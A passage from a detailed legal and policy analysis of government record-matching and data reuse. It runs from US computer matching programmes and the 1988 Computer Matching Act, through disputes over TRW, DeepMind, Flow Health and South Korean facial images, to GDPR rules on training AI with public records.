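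The other part of the disagreement was about error, and a 1982 match in Massachusetts counts heavily against Kusserow's sampling method. The state compared welfare recipients with bank customers and found about 600 people whose accounts seemed too large. It sent termination notices to about 160 of them. More than 110 of those notices rested on mistakes, such as a wrong Social Security number or an account that held money in trust for a burial. Checking a sample would have revealed the high error rate, but only checking each case could have shown which families were about to lose their income wrongly.

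Claimants in the state had already won some protection in court. They had challenged a fraud investigation that began with a match, and Judge Garrity granted them a temporary restraining order in *15,844 Welfare Recipients v. King* (1979). The state eventually had to restore benefits where fraud investigators had improperly acted as caseworkers, or caseworkers as fraud investigators. But the remedy concerned how officials handled the hits, and the state could still run matches.

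### The 1986 study

By then nobody knew how many matches the government was running. The Office of Technology Assessment surveyed the main federal agencies, and more than 140 of their offices replied. Eleven cabinet departments and four independent agencies reported 110 matching programmes between 1980 and April 1985. One programme can involve many matches, and the study gives the total number of matches as 553 in one place and about 700 in another. The annual number nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984. OMB received only 56 reports of matching programmes from 1979 to 1984, partly because its definition left many out and partly because agencies didn't always report.

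Agencies could supply figures on records and hits for only a fifth of the matches. Those matches alone used more than 2 billion separate records, and because agencies used many of them more than once, the total number of records compared exceeded 7 billion.

Thirty-seven of the offices that replied took part in matching. Three of them analysed costs and benefits before a match and four did so afterwards. Sixteen said that a law required or authorised their matches, though about a third of the offices cited only a general statute, such as one creating an inspector general. Three said that the people concerned had given written consent.

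The share of hits that proved accurate ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent. The Department of Education compared about 10 million records to find federal employees who had defaulted on student loans, and its officials reported that all 46,860 hits were correct. The Commerce Department looked for employees collecting unemployment benefit and confirmed about 10 per cent of its 98 hits. These figures are hard to compare because it is easier to establish that someone is behind on a loan than that they are ineligible for a benefit. But they do show that an agency cannot assume its hits are reliable just because another agency's were.

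The study found no firm evidence that matching saved money overall. It took into account research by David Greenberg and Douglas Wolf on four local systems that compared welfare claims with wages. The estimated benefits exceeded the costs in all four, by 19 to 167 per cent. But Greenberg and Wolf had deliberately chosen well-run systems with good wage data and enough staff to follow up the hits, and they warned that matching might fail elsewhere.

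The office concluded that electronic record-keeping had eroded the Privacy Act's protections. It reasoned that the Act relied on individuals to notice and challenge misuse of their own records, which they could hardly do when agencies exchanged whole files. It warned that matching and shared databases were creating a national database in practice, although Congress had never approved one.

### The Act of 1988, step by step

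A bill to regulate matching was before the Senate in 1986. In *S. 2756, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1986*, GAO judged that the bill would control the exchange of data without preventing agencies from finding errors. A later version became law on 18 October 1988 as the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*, which amended the Privacy Act.

The new rules apply to two kinds of "matching program", as the Act defines the term. The first is a computerised comparison of two or more automated systems of records, or of one such system with non-federal records, to check who is eligible for a federal benefit, whether recipients are following the rules, or who owes money under a benefit programme. The second compares federal personnel or payroll records with each other or with non-federal records. The definition covers applicants for benefits as well as recipients,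 whereas the 1982 guidelines had left out checks on individual applicants.

Suppose Ohio's welfare agency wants to repeat Project Match by comparing its claimants with the federal payroll. The federal agency that holds the payroll records, called the source agency, cannot release them until the two agencies have signed a matching agreement. The agreement must state the legal authority for the match, each item of data the agencies will use, the approximate number of records and a specific estimate of any savings. It must also state how the agencies will protect the records and when Ohio will return or destroy them. Ohio may not copy the payroll data or pass them on unless a law requires it or the match could not work otherwise.

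The agencies must send the agreement to two congressional committees and give a copy to anyone who asks. It takes effect no sooner than 30 days after the committees receive it. Because a state is involved, the federal agency must also publish a notice in the *Federal Register* at least 30 days before the match. The agreement can last up to 18 months. It can be extended once, for up to a year, if nothing about the match changes and both sides certify that they have kept to the terms.

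Before a match can begin, the federal agency's Data Integrity Board, a panel of its own senior officials, must approve the matching agreement. The board may do so only if a cost-benefit analysis shows that the match is likely to be cost-effective. OMB had dropped this kind of analysis in 1982, and the 1988 law restored it with two exceptions. The board can waive the analysis in writing under OMB's guidelines, and a match specifically required by statute needs no analysis before the first approval.

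If a claimant's number turns up on the payroll, the law as enacted in 1988 forbids Ohio to cut or stop her benefit because of the match until an officer or employee of the agency has independently verified it. Where relevant, that person must confirm the amount of the income or asset, whether the claimant actually had it for her own use, and when. A check on use would have identified the burial accounts in Massachusetts.

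Ohio must then send the claimant its findings and tell her how to contest them. It must wait 30 days or the benefit programme's own notice period, whichever is longer, before reducing a payment. It may act sooner only if the delay could threaten public health or safety. The federal agency must stop supplying records if it has reason to believe that Ohio is ignoring these duties or breaking the agreement.

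These steps mainly address error. Shattuck's point about suspicion still applies, because an agency can compare the files without evidence against anyone. The Act states that its amendments do not authorise a national data bank, the direct linking of agencies' computer systems or any match that other law forbids. It also does not authorise disclosing records for matching to anyone other than a federal, state or local agency, although its definition of a recipient agency includes that agency's contractors.

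### Why an inspector general may not take the chair

Every Data Integrity Board must include the agency's inspector general, if it has one, and the official responsible for carrying out the Privacy Act there. The inspector general may not be chairman. The Act gives no reason for this, but the rule may be meant to keep inspectors general from leading the review of matches they have proposed. The drafters expected inspectors general to propose matches, since the Act allows an inspector general whose proposal is rejected by both the board and OMB to report the rejection to the head of the agency and to Congress.

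Recent history made this a real concern. HEW's inspector general had asked Congress for more matching, Kusserow was among matching's best-known defenders, and the council that helped weaken the guidelines worked closely with inspectors general. There was still good reason to give inspectors general a seat, since few officials knew more about fraud or the quality of an agency's records. The compromise is a mild conflict-of-interest rule, of a kind that later law developed much further for officials and contractors. It doesn't require an inspector general to leave the room or abstain when the board considers the inspector general's own match.

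If a board refuses a match, either party to the agreement can appeal to the director of OMB, who may approve the match after finding it lawful, likely to be cost-effective and in the public interest. The approval takes effect 30 days after the director reports it to Congress.

### What the Act leaves out

Some comparisons fall outside the definition of a matching program, so they need no matching agreement or board approval, and the Act's rules on verification and notice do not apply to them. The exclusions are:

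- matches that produce aggregate statistics without personal identifiers
- matches for a research or statistical project whose specific data may not be used in decisions about particular people's rights, benefits or privileges
- matches by a criminal law enforcement agency to gather evidence against named people, once it has opened a specific investigation of them
- certain tax matches, including those for tax administration and for intercepting refunds
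- routine administrative matches that use mainly federal personnel records, and matches in which an agency uses only its own systems of records, provided in both cases that the purpose is not to take adverse action against federal personnel
- matches for foreign counterintelligence or for background checks on federal and contractor staff who need security clearances.

The exclusion for an agency's own records is wider than it looks because an entire cabinet department can count as one agency under the Privacy Act. Its proviso protects federal personnel, but not members of the public who receive benefits. In 1983 Kusserow's department held both the Social Security and the Medicare records, so Project Spectre, one of the best arguments for matching, would apparently have been entirely exempt from the 1988 Act.

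The research exclusion revives a distinction from the National Data Center dispute of the 1960s, when planners said they would link people's records only for studying groups. The Act lets an economist link school records to later earnings without a board's approval, even if this exposes records that name millions of people, provided that nobody may use the project's specific data to decide an individual's case.

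That condition is harder to apply to what researchers learn from a list of names than to the list itself. For example, researchers might link benefit claims to wage records and find that people with irregular working hours are overpaid more often. An agency that cuts someone's benefit because of their entry in the linked file has used the specific data, but an agency that applies the general finding to a new applicant arguably has not. Whether training a model counts as a match at all is a separate legal question.

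### The 1993 evaluation

*Computer Matching* (1993), a report by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), examined how agencies were applying the Act five years after it passed. It identified 71 matching programmes at 14 federal agencies, covered by 447 agreements, and reviewed 277 of those agreements in depth. Its main finding was that the Act had little effect on the quality of decisions and supporting analyses.

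The cost-benefit analyses were poor. In 41 per cent of cases the agency had not tried to estimate costs, benefits or both, according to a summary in *Computer-Matching* (Clarke and Dixon, 1994). Where agencies had estimated both, they left out reasonable items, gave inadequate support for the savings they claimed and did not check afterwards whether the savings had appeared. GAO had advised in 1986 that an analysis should count the effects on six groups, including the agencies' clients, the justice system and the general public, but the 1993 review found that costs and benefits to other agencies and the public were often missing.

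The boards generally accepted these analyses despite their flaws. GAO found no case in which a board had refused a new match or permanently cancelled an existing one, and no evidence that boards used privacy requirements to decide whether to approve a match. The new procedures had also not affected the most important review, the agency's own decision to conduct a match.

A board that never refuses a proposal may still discourage bad ones, and there is some later evidence of deterrence. GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (2014) reports that officials in inspectors general's offices at four agencies said the need for board approval and the length of the process discouraged them from matching. But delay deters useful matches as well as wasteful ones. The proposals that did reach the boards before 1993 were often badly supported, so high quality can't explain the absence of refusals.

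One technical explanation was that agencies had no agreed way to show that a match was likely to be cost-effective, which the Act required them to do. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1987) had reported to Congress, more than a year before the Act passed, that no established method existed and that routine analysis could not capture some costs and benefits. OMB could have prescribed a method but issued no specific guidance, so agencies used very different ones. The necessary information was often missing too. GAO's 1990 review of the states' income-checking system, also titled *Computer Matching*, found that most states weren't collecting enough data on costs and benefits.

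Gary Condit, the California Democrat who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, put more of the blame on the agencies. He said that they ignored the law or interpreted it "to suit their own bureaucratic convenience", and that OMB had done little to help. He also questioned whether agencies could be expected to police their own operations. The head of the agency that wants a match chooses the members of its Data Integrity Board, so better guidance would not solve this problem. Sweden had given the job to a separate Data Inspection Board, and agencies needed its permission for many links between files. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the Swedish board approved 80 to 90 per cent of the proposals it received.

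## Companies that built products on government records, 1989 to 2022

The 1988 Act covered matches that government ran to check benefits, debts and payrolls. While Congress was writing it, the Social Security Administration (SSA) was considering a match far larger than Project Match for a private company, the credit bureau TRW. TRW wanted to find incorrect Social Security numbers in its files, and eventually asked SSA to check about 140 million numbers. In three later disputes, in Britain, the United States and South Korea, companies wanted public records to develop medical software or AI.

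### TRW's credit files

The main documents on TRW are in the appendix to the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *SSA's Toll-Free Telephone System* (1989), the record of a hearing mostly about the agency's new phone line. TRW first asked for the checks in November 1980. SSA refused because it decided that keeping public confidence in the privacy of its files and saving its resources for its main job mattered more than finding a credit bureau's errors. But it later ran the same kind of check for other credit firms, including about three million names and numbers for Citicorp.

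TRW tried again in 1985, and SSA agreed to a test. The company paid $959.77, and by March 1987 the agency had checked 151,953 numbers. SSA had meanwhile doubled its price for the full job to about a cent per number, and an official noted that the increase "did not seem to bother them".

TRW supplied a tape of names and Social Security numbers. SSA's computer compared each pair with the agency's master file, put an "N" beside every pair that did not match and left the others blank. SSA called this "negative verification" and had long maintained that it disclosed nothing, because it reported only that the agency had no such record. Officials also apparently believed that FOIA required them to answer, much as the Civil Service Commission had reasoned in Project Match.

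In December 1988, Donald Gonya, SSA's chief counsel, rejected the claim that nothing was disclosed, which his office had accepted for years. An "N" meant that a pair was wrong, so a blank meant that it was right, and TRW was willing to pay more than $900,000 for that information. SSA therefore needed each person's consent under the Privacy Act unless FOIA required the disclosure. FOIA exempts a "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy", so SSA had to weigh privacy against the public interest. Gonya thought the privacy interest was weak because people had already given their numbers to lenders and federal law restricted what a credit bureau could do with them. He concluded that SSA could lawfully decide either way.

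Kirk Nemer, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, disagreed in April 1989. He saw only a commercial interest in the checks and concluded that they apparently violated the Privacy Act. SSA's regulation favours his view, because it stated that disclosing information for commercial purposes usually serves little or no public interest, though Gonya was right that accurate credit files can help borrowers and make fraud harder. Both lawyers noted that SSA had published no routine use covering credit bureaus. The Act's ban on selling names and addresses was little help in challenging the checks, since TRW had supplied the names itself.

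Senator David Pryor, who chaired the hearing on Monday 10 April, called the checks "potentially the largest breach of confidentiality in the history of this program". That Thursday, SSA's commissioner, Dorcas Hardy, stopped the checks for banks and credit bureaus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social Security Files Barred in Credit Checks*. The agency never checked TRW's 140 million numbers, though it kept verifying numbers for employers. Pryor complained that the decision came too late for the people whose numbers SSA had already checked.

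### The Royal Free hospital and DeepMind

The Royal Free, a London hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), gave DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, identifiable information on about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app that detects acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and alerts clinicians. The agreement, which the trust signed with Google UK in September 2015, covered people who had come for treatment in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*.

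The trust argued that this was legally direct care, for which British hospitals routinely share information without asking patients each time. Royal Free London (2016) told Fiona Caldicott, the government's adviser on patient data, that Streams was very different from tools that search a whole population's records for trends. It also described DeepMind as a data processor, a company that handles information on someone else's behalf. The argument fits an alert about a patient on a ward, but it fits the other records less well because most of the 1.6 million people were not under a clinician's care when the trust handed over their data for testing.

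The campaign group medConfidential complained to Caldicott and the data protection regulator in June 2016. That November the trust replaced the Google UK agreement with contracts made directly with DeepMind. Powis (2016), the trust's medical director, sent Caldicott copies of the contracts, a patient leaflet and a privacy assessment dated a week after the contracts. Caldicott (2016) replied that she appreciated the benefits of such apps but that transparency was "absolutely paramount". In February 2017 she called the legal basis for developing Streams "inappropriate", according to medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017).

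The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled on 3 July 2017 that the trust had broken the law. HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) lists breaches of at least four of the eight data protection principles then in force. Elizabeth Denham, the commissioner, said in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their information. Her office also faulted the contract and was not persuaded that a safety test needed so many people's records. The ICO's announcement describes testing an app and does not mention training a model.

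The trust had to establish a proper legal basis, explain how it would respect its duty of confidence, complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit. The ICO could have fined it up to £500,000 but did not. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* explains that a fine required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress, which would have been hard to show. DeepMind's app, Streams, could keep using the data. An independent review cited in IAPP's *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law* found that DeepMind had not broken the law, because it was only a data processor, which left the trust responsible for the breach.

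### Veterans' records and Flow Health

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) nearly released far more. In October 2016 its information technology office signed a five-year research agreement with Flow Health, a San Francisco start-up. The VA Office of Inspector General's *False Statements and Concealment of Material Information by VA Information Technology Staff* (2021) reports that VA promised the company continually updated records of everyone VA had ever treated. VA also promised genetic data from the Million Veteran Program, a research project on how genes and military service affect health. Flow Health put the total at 22 million veterans, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VA, Flow Health Partner on Precision Medicine for Veterans* (2016). The company planned to train AI on the records to predict disease and recommend treatment for individual patients.

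VA relied on a 1986 law that lets federal laboratories do research with private partners. It had designated part of its technology office as a laboratory in 2015. VA's medical research office had detailed rules for agreements with such partners, but those rules did not apply to the new laboratory, which had no rules of its own.

Staff who read the draft found serious problems. A privacy officer warned that HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, forbids using identifiable records for research without proper authorisation. HIPAA defines research as any systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, which would probably include training many medical models. A research official warned that volunteers in the Million Veteran Program might not have consented to letting an outside company use their data. Another official pointed out that VA had assigned no privacy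 staff to oversee the transfers and had not required Flow Health's employees to take its privacy training.

The official who had to approve the agreement did not hear these objections. A program manager removed him from the email discussion and later told him, "We completed a review and have concurrence on privacy and security." The manager also forwarded several of the experts' emails to Flow Health's chief executive.

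Senior officials learned of the agreement from news coverage of Flow Health's press release. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) cancelled the agreement on 20 December 2016, before any records had been transferred. VA's *Press Inquiry* (2017) explains that the agreement might violate regulations, VA policy and the department's commitment to protect veterans' data. The inspector general found that the program manager and a colleague had made false statements, but found no evidence that either had a financial interest in the company and could not establish their motive. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, and both employees still worked for VA in January 2021. VA's internal review had failed, and the company might have received the records if it had not publicized the agreement.

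### South Korean travellers' photographs

South Korea's Ministry of Justice, which runs border control, began a project with the Ministry of Science and ICT in 2019 to build an AI system that would recognise travellers without scanning their passports. Hankyoreh's *S. Korean government provided 170M facial images obtained in immigration process* (2021) reported that private companies had received about 120 million photographs of foreigners and used 100 million for training and 20 million for testing. The project also used 57.6 million facial images of Koreans who had signed up for automated passport gates. Along with the photographs, the Ministry of Justice supplied each traveller's nationality, gender and age.

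These figures are for images, not people. *Insights from the Incheon Airport Case in South Korea* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) gives a total of more than 170 million individuals, but the Korean images alone outnumber the country's population. In 2018 the ministry held over 200 million photographs of about 90 million foreigners. At that ratio, 120 million photographs would show just over 50 million people.

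Existing airport gates compared a traveller's face with a single passport photograph. The companies were developing software to search the whole database for a face caught on camera, and training it to detect unusual behaviour. The ministry acknowledged that it had not asked travellers for consent. It argued that it had collected the photographs to confirm identity, and that building a better way to do so fell within the same purpose.

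South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) investigated from December 2021 to April 2022 and largely agreed. It treated the photographs as ordinary personal information but the facial features extracted from them as sensitive information, which an agency may process only with consent or if another law requires or permits it. According to Lee and colleagues, the commission found that permission in the Immigration Act. The Act's purpose is safe border control and it allows inspections by machine, so the commission concluded that training an AI system for the border was part of the original purpose. Lee and colleagues are sceptical of such broad readings and argue that policing with facial recognition needs more specific authority from the legislature.

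The commission also had to decide whether the companies were contractors or third parties. Korean law allows an agency to hand records to a contractor that works on its behalf, but sets different conditions for giving them to a third party. The country's Supreme Court distinguishes the two partly by whether the recipient has an "independent interest" beyond its fee. The commission found that the companies had none, so they counted as contractors. The only reported penalty against the ministry was a fine of 1 million won, about $700, for failing to disclose who the contractors were and what they were doing.

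Campaigners had already disputed that the companies had no interest of their own. At a press conference covered by a Korean legal newspaper, Chang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights said that more than ten companies had used the photographs to improve their own products, and that many had obtained patents (Son, 2022). Several companies were developing systems at once, and the government would choose only one. If Chang's account is accurate, the commission's finding is hard to accept, because the companies that were not chosen would still have had better products to sell elsewhere.

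Travellers also took the dispute to the Constitutional Court, which dismissed their complaint in February 2026 without deciding whether the government had violated their rights. The court reasoned that the project had ended in December 2021, the photographs had been destroyed in March 2022, and the government had no plans for a similar project. Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Petition Over Providing Immigration Biometric Data* puts the number of companies at 24. Destroying the photographs did not by itself remove any improvements the companies had already made to their software.

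### Comparing the objections

| Case | Purpose | Notice or consent | Contract | Volume of data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRW | Objection: a purely commercial use | Objection: no consent and no published routine use | Not at issue | Not the legal objection | SSA stopped the checks |
| Royal Free | Objection: no proper legal basis for the testing | Objection: patients not adequately informed | Objection: inadequate terms | Objection: more than the test needed | Changes ordered, no fine |
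| Flow Health | Objection: research without proper authorisation | Objection: volunteers' consent might not cover it | Objection: no privacy training required | Concern: large transfers without dedicated oversight | VA cancelled before any transfer |
| South Korea | Accepted | Objection: contractors not disclosed | Accepted | No reported objection | Fine of 1 million won |

The objections to TRW came from Congress and its lawyers, while those to Flow Health came mainly from VA staff. Only the Royal Free and South Korean cases led to a regulator's ruling.

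Lack of notice or consent was a problem in all four cases, but it is the easiest fault to correct. The Korean ministry could have complied with the disclosure rule by publishing a list of contractors, but travellers would still have had no right to refuse under that rule.

Disputes about purpose are more serious because they can stop a project. The outcome depends heavily on how broadly an authority defines the original purpose. The Korean commission defined it as border control as a whole, which easily covered training software for the border. The Royal Free tried to define its purpose broadly as patient care, but British officials distinguished treating a patient from testing an app on patients' records. European law has its own tests for whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one.

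When the authorities intervened mattered at least as much. The SSA and the VA cancelled their largest releases before the companies received any records. The British and Korean authorities intervened after the transfers, and neither is reported to have made a company give up its software.

### What de-identification settled

De-identification means removing names and other details so that a record no longer readily points to a particular person. Under the "safe harbor" in HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, records qualify as de-identified once their holder has removed a fixed list of identifiers and has no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. HIPAA then no longer restricts their release or requires patients' authorisation.

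VA later gave DeepMind de-identified veterans' records, which DeepMind used to train a model that predicts acute kidney injury. Tomašev and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2019 that the records met the safe-harbor standard. De-identifying the records largely resolved the objection VA's privacy officer had raised to Flow Health, but it left open who should own or profit from the model and whether veterans should have any say in it.

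It also left some risk of re-identification. When one of VA's lawyers reviewed the Flow Health agreement in 2016, a colleague who specialised in information law told her that the health service was "very concerned" that someone could re-identify even safe-harbor records. Genetic data are especially hard to protect this way because a person's genome is itself distinctive.

When records are de-identified is just as important. Flow Health said it would de-identify patients' information "during analysis", but its agreement called for VA to hand over identifiable records first, so that the company could link them with data from commercial insurers and health providers.

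Some products cannot work without data that identifies people. A model can learn the warning signs of kidney failure from records without names, but an app like Streams has to show a clinician which patient is in danger. Removing identities is even harder for face recognition, because photographs that no longer identify anyone are of little use for training the software.

South Korea has since changed its law to allow for such cases. According to the PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), legislators voted on 20 August 2026 to let organisations reuse lawfully collected personal information for AI when development would be difficult with pseudonymised or anonymised data, or when the information is necessary for AI development in the public interest. The PIPC must review such uses, and organisations must disclose them in their privacy policies.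 Organisations handling sensitive data must also assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. The law takes effect six months after promulgation.

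## European and British rules on reusing public records for training

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European law on personal data, has applied across the European Union since May 2018. Norway follows it too, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Unlike the US Privacy Act, the GDPR binds companies as well as public bodies, and it protects computerised records whether or not anyone retrieves them by name. Training a model on identifiable benefit claims therefore falls under the GDPR whether the agency or a contractor does it.

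A public body that wants to train AI on its records must show that the new purpose is compatible with the one it collected them for. It also needs a legal basis for the training.

### Compatible purposes

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists what an organisation must consider when it judges whether a new use of personal data is compatible with the original purpose: the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names and numbers with codes). The organisation can skip this test if the person consents, or if a law authorises the new use as a necessary and proportionate way to protect an important public interest.

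If the warehouse worker who quit over unsafe staffing had claimed unemployment benefit in an EU country, the factors would apply quite differently to the agency's own model than to a vendor's product.

| Factor | Agency trains a model to question later claimants | Vendor trains a product for employers who contest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Close, since both concern the same benefit | Weak |
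| Context | The worker had to answer, but was dealing with this agency | The worker had to answer and has no relationship with the vendor |
| Nature of the data | Claims may mention health | The same |
| Consequences | Small for the worker, larger for later claimants | Employers gain help against claimants, perhaps including this one |
| Safeguards | The agency can keep records and model in its own systems | The vendor keeps the model and sells its use |

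The agency's project would probably pass and the vendor's would probably fail, but the GDPR sets no weights for the factors. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, has not settled how the test applies to training, and its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) left that to each regulator.

The GDPR does not treat reuse for scientific research or statistics as incompatible with the original purpose if the organisation adopts suitable safeguards, including using no more personal data than it needs. The law's preamble defines research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, so a developer can argue that building a model qualifies. That argument weakens once officials use the model in daily casework. The provision for statistics is narrower, because the preamble excludes results used to support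 decisions about a particular person. The US Office of Management and Budget made much the same distinction for American agencies.

Consent seldom solves the problem. Under the GDPR, people must give it freely, and the preamble warns against relying on it where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when a public authority is asking. Consent works better where people can refuse without consequences. Norway's welfare agency, Nav, usually relies on it for interviews and user tests, but bases most of its other processing on statute.

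### Power to use a model and power to train one

Public bodies mostly rely on Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR, which allows processing that is necessary for a public task or the exercise of official authority. EU or national law must provide the basis for that processing. An agency performing its official tasks cannot claim a "legitimate interest", the flexible basis that many companies use.

The Norwegian agency NAV learned how much depends on the wording of national law. When someone has been on sick leave for 26 weeks, NAV must hold a meeting with that person, the employer and the doctor or other professional who certified the absence, unless a meeting is clearly unnecessary. Its advisers must decide in week 17 whether to hold one. NAV suspected that many meetings wasted everyone's time, so it built a model to predict who would still be on sick leave. Advisers would see the prediction along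 with three factors pointing to a longer absence and three pointing to a shorter one.

The Norwegian data protection regulator, Datatilsynet, examined the project in its sandbox, where it advises organisations on unsettled legal questions. NAV's tool was almost ready for use when it entered the sandbox. Datatilsynet's final report, *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), distinguished between developing the model and running it.

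NAV could probably use the model to support an adviser's decision on whether a meeting was needed, because existing statutes required NAV to make that decision and let it collect the information for it. The same statutes were a doubtful basis for training the model, because they covered only the case in front of the adviser. Training used far more records, about people who were no longer on sick leave, including diagnoses, earlier absences and free text from sick notes. The regulator reasoned that more intrusive processing requires a clearer law authorising it, and former claimants could not have learned from these statutes that NAV might use their records to develop AI.

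Datatilsynet treated a legal basis for development as a precondition for using the model, so the doubt about training also applied to the finished tool. If the training lacked a legal basis, NAV could not make up for that by pointing to the benefits of the predictions.

The Norwegian approach suits compulsory records better than a more generous reading of the statute would. Almost any model an agency builds can be described as helping with its work, so under the generous reading the statute would hardly limit training. The argument for the generous reading is that NAV was trying to perform the same statutory duty better, and the GDPR's preamble suggests that a compatible new use needs no separate legal basis. South Korea's commission used similar reasoning when it accepted training on travellers' photographs as part of border control.

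Datatilsynet's conclusions were advice, and NAV remained responsible for its own legal assessment. In *NAV*, an English summary, the regulator observes that laws permitting agencies to process personal information are seldom worded to allow machine learning. It called for explicit legislation before NAV developed the model further, partly so that the public could be consulted. An April 2026 copy of NAV's privacy statement lists developing and improving its systems among its uses of personal data, but a privacy statement cannot make up for a missing statutory power.

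Denmark's regulator, also called Datatilsynet, makes the same division between building and running a system. Its guidance, *The use of artificial intelligence by public authorities* (2023), discusses the legal bases for each stage separately. Those for training include a Danish provision on research and statistics.

### When a contractor becomes a controller

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor must follow the controller's documented instructions. A processor that starts making those decisions itself counts as a controller for that processing under Article 28(10), even if it is named as a processor in the contract.

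If a benefits agency hires a company to host a tool that drafts letters to claimants, the company is a processor while it runs the tool. It can remain one if the agency instructs it to fine-tune a model for the agency's sole use. DeepMind was also a processor in the Royal Free case. The company becomes a controller if it keeps the drafts that officials corrected and uses them to improve a product it sells to other customers, because it is then pursuing its own purpose.

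A company that trains a model on an agency's records needs its own legal basis for using the personal data in them. The agency's public task will not normally cover a commercial product, so the company would probably claim a legitimate interest. Under the European Data Protection Board's three-step test, it must identify a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override its own.

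Improving a product could meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet if synthetic letters or far fewer real ones would be enough. For the third, the Board considers what people could reasonably expect, given where the data came from and their relationship with the company. A claimant writing to a benefits office may never have heard of its software supplier.

The GDPR also prohibits processing health information unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one. The EU's highest court has held that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. This could easily happen with a batch of claimants' letters, since one of them may mention a diagnosis.

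Letting the company reuse the letters is also a new use by the agency, so the release has to pass the compatibility test and the agency needs a legal basis for it. A contract clause that permits product improvement does not meet either requirement.

### When a model counts as personal data

If a trained model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to it. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board whether every model trained on personal data was anonymous, and the Board said no that December. A model tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it, for example, is plainly not anonymous. Other models may hold personal information in their parameters although nobody designed them to reveal it.

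A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that someone with direct access could extract that person's information from the model or that users could obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that would reveal one claimant with a rare disease is not anonymous, even if the average risk is low.

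The EDPB wants developers to provide evidence, including records of how they selected the data, what they did to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted known attacks. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks the tester tried.

Regulators may require less testing of a model that only an agency's employees can use than of one released to the public. A model considered anonymous inside a secure environment may therefore need a new assessment before a vendor sells it outside that environment.

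### What happens after unlawful training

A regulator that finds unlawful training can fine the developer, restrict the processing for a time or order it to erase the records concerned. If erasing only those records isn't possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole training set, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, and the EDPB notes that a developer may be able to remedy the breach by retraining the model.

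How unlawful training affects a model's later use depends on what the model retains and who runs it. If the model still holds personal data and the original developer deploys it, the regulator decides case by case how far the breach affects that use. A different organisation that acquires the model, such as an agency buying it, must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. It should look at where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has already found a breach.

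If the developer has made the model anonymous, the Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it and that the unlawful training should not affect that use. This seems to encourage developers to take records illegally and profit from the resulting model, although regulators can still act on the original training. A buyer of an anonymous model also faces much less legal risk than a buyer of one that retains personal data.

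The opinion is general guidance for regulators. It does not analyse compatibility or the rules on sensitive data, both of which matter a great deal for public records.

### New routes in EU law

Norway's sandbox could advise NAV but could not give it a power it lacked. Article 59 of the EU's 2024 AI Act goes further and lets developers in an official AI sandbox reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, if the system serves a substantial public interest in one of a few fields. Those fields include public health and the quality and efficiency of public services, so a benefits model could qualify.

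To reuse personal data in a sandbox under the AI Act, a developer must need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, and anonymised or synthetic data must be inadequate for that purpose. The developer must keep the data in an isolated environment, log its work and delete the personal data when its participation or the retention period ends. The processing may not lead to decisions affecting the people in the records, and personal data created in the sandbox may not leave it. If a model retains personal data in the sense of the EDPB's opinion, this last condition would seem to prevent the model from leaving the sandbox too.

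The European Health Data Space, a regulation that entered into force in March 2025, creates a broader route for health records. It expressly permits training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems, as part of health research. A company or university applies to a national health data access body for a permit and works on the data in a secure environment. Patients do not have to consent but can opt out. The regulation bans uses such as advertising and decisions that harm people on the basis of their health data. Users may download only non-personal data, so whether a developer can remove its model from the secure environment depends on whether the model is anonymous. Most of these rules apply from March 2029.

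In November 2025 the European Commission proposed wider changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The first change would recognise developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest, subject to balancing and safeguards. Another would create a limited exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set or model despite efforts to keep them out. The package would also treat further use for research as compatible with the original purpose without applying the factors in Article 6(4), and would narrow the definition of personal data for organisations that cannot identify the people concerned. Vendors would gain more from the first change than agencies, which cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks. The proposals have no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt them.

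### Foresight and the family doctors

Foresight, the model trained on English health records, had many of the safeguards in these laws. The researchers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), describe eight datasets with about 8 billion medical events. Industry partners could not see the data or the model, or influence the research questions, and the model had to stay inside NHS England's secure environment. The data were available only for research related to Covid-19, according to the slides.

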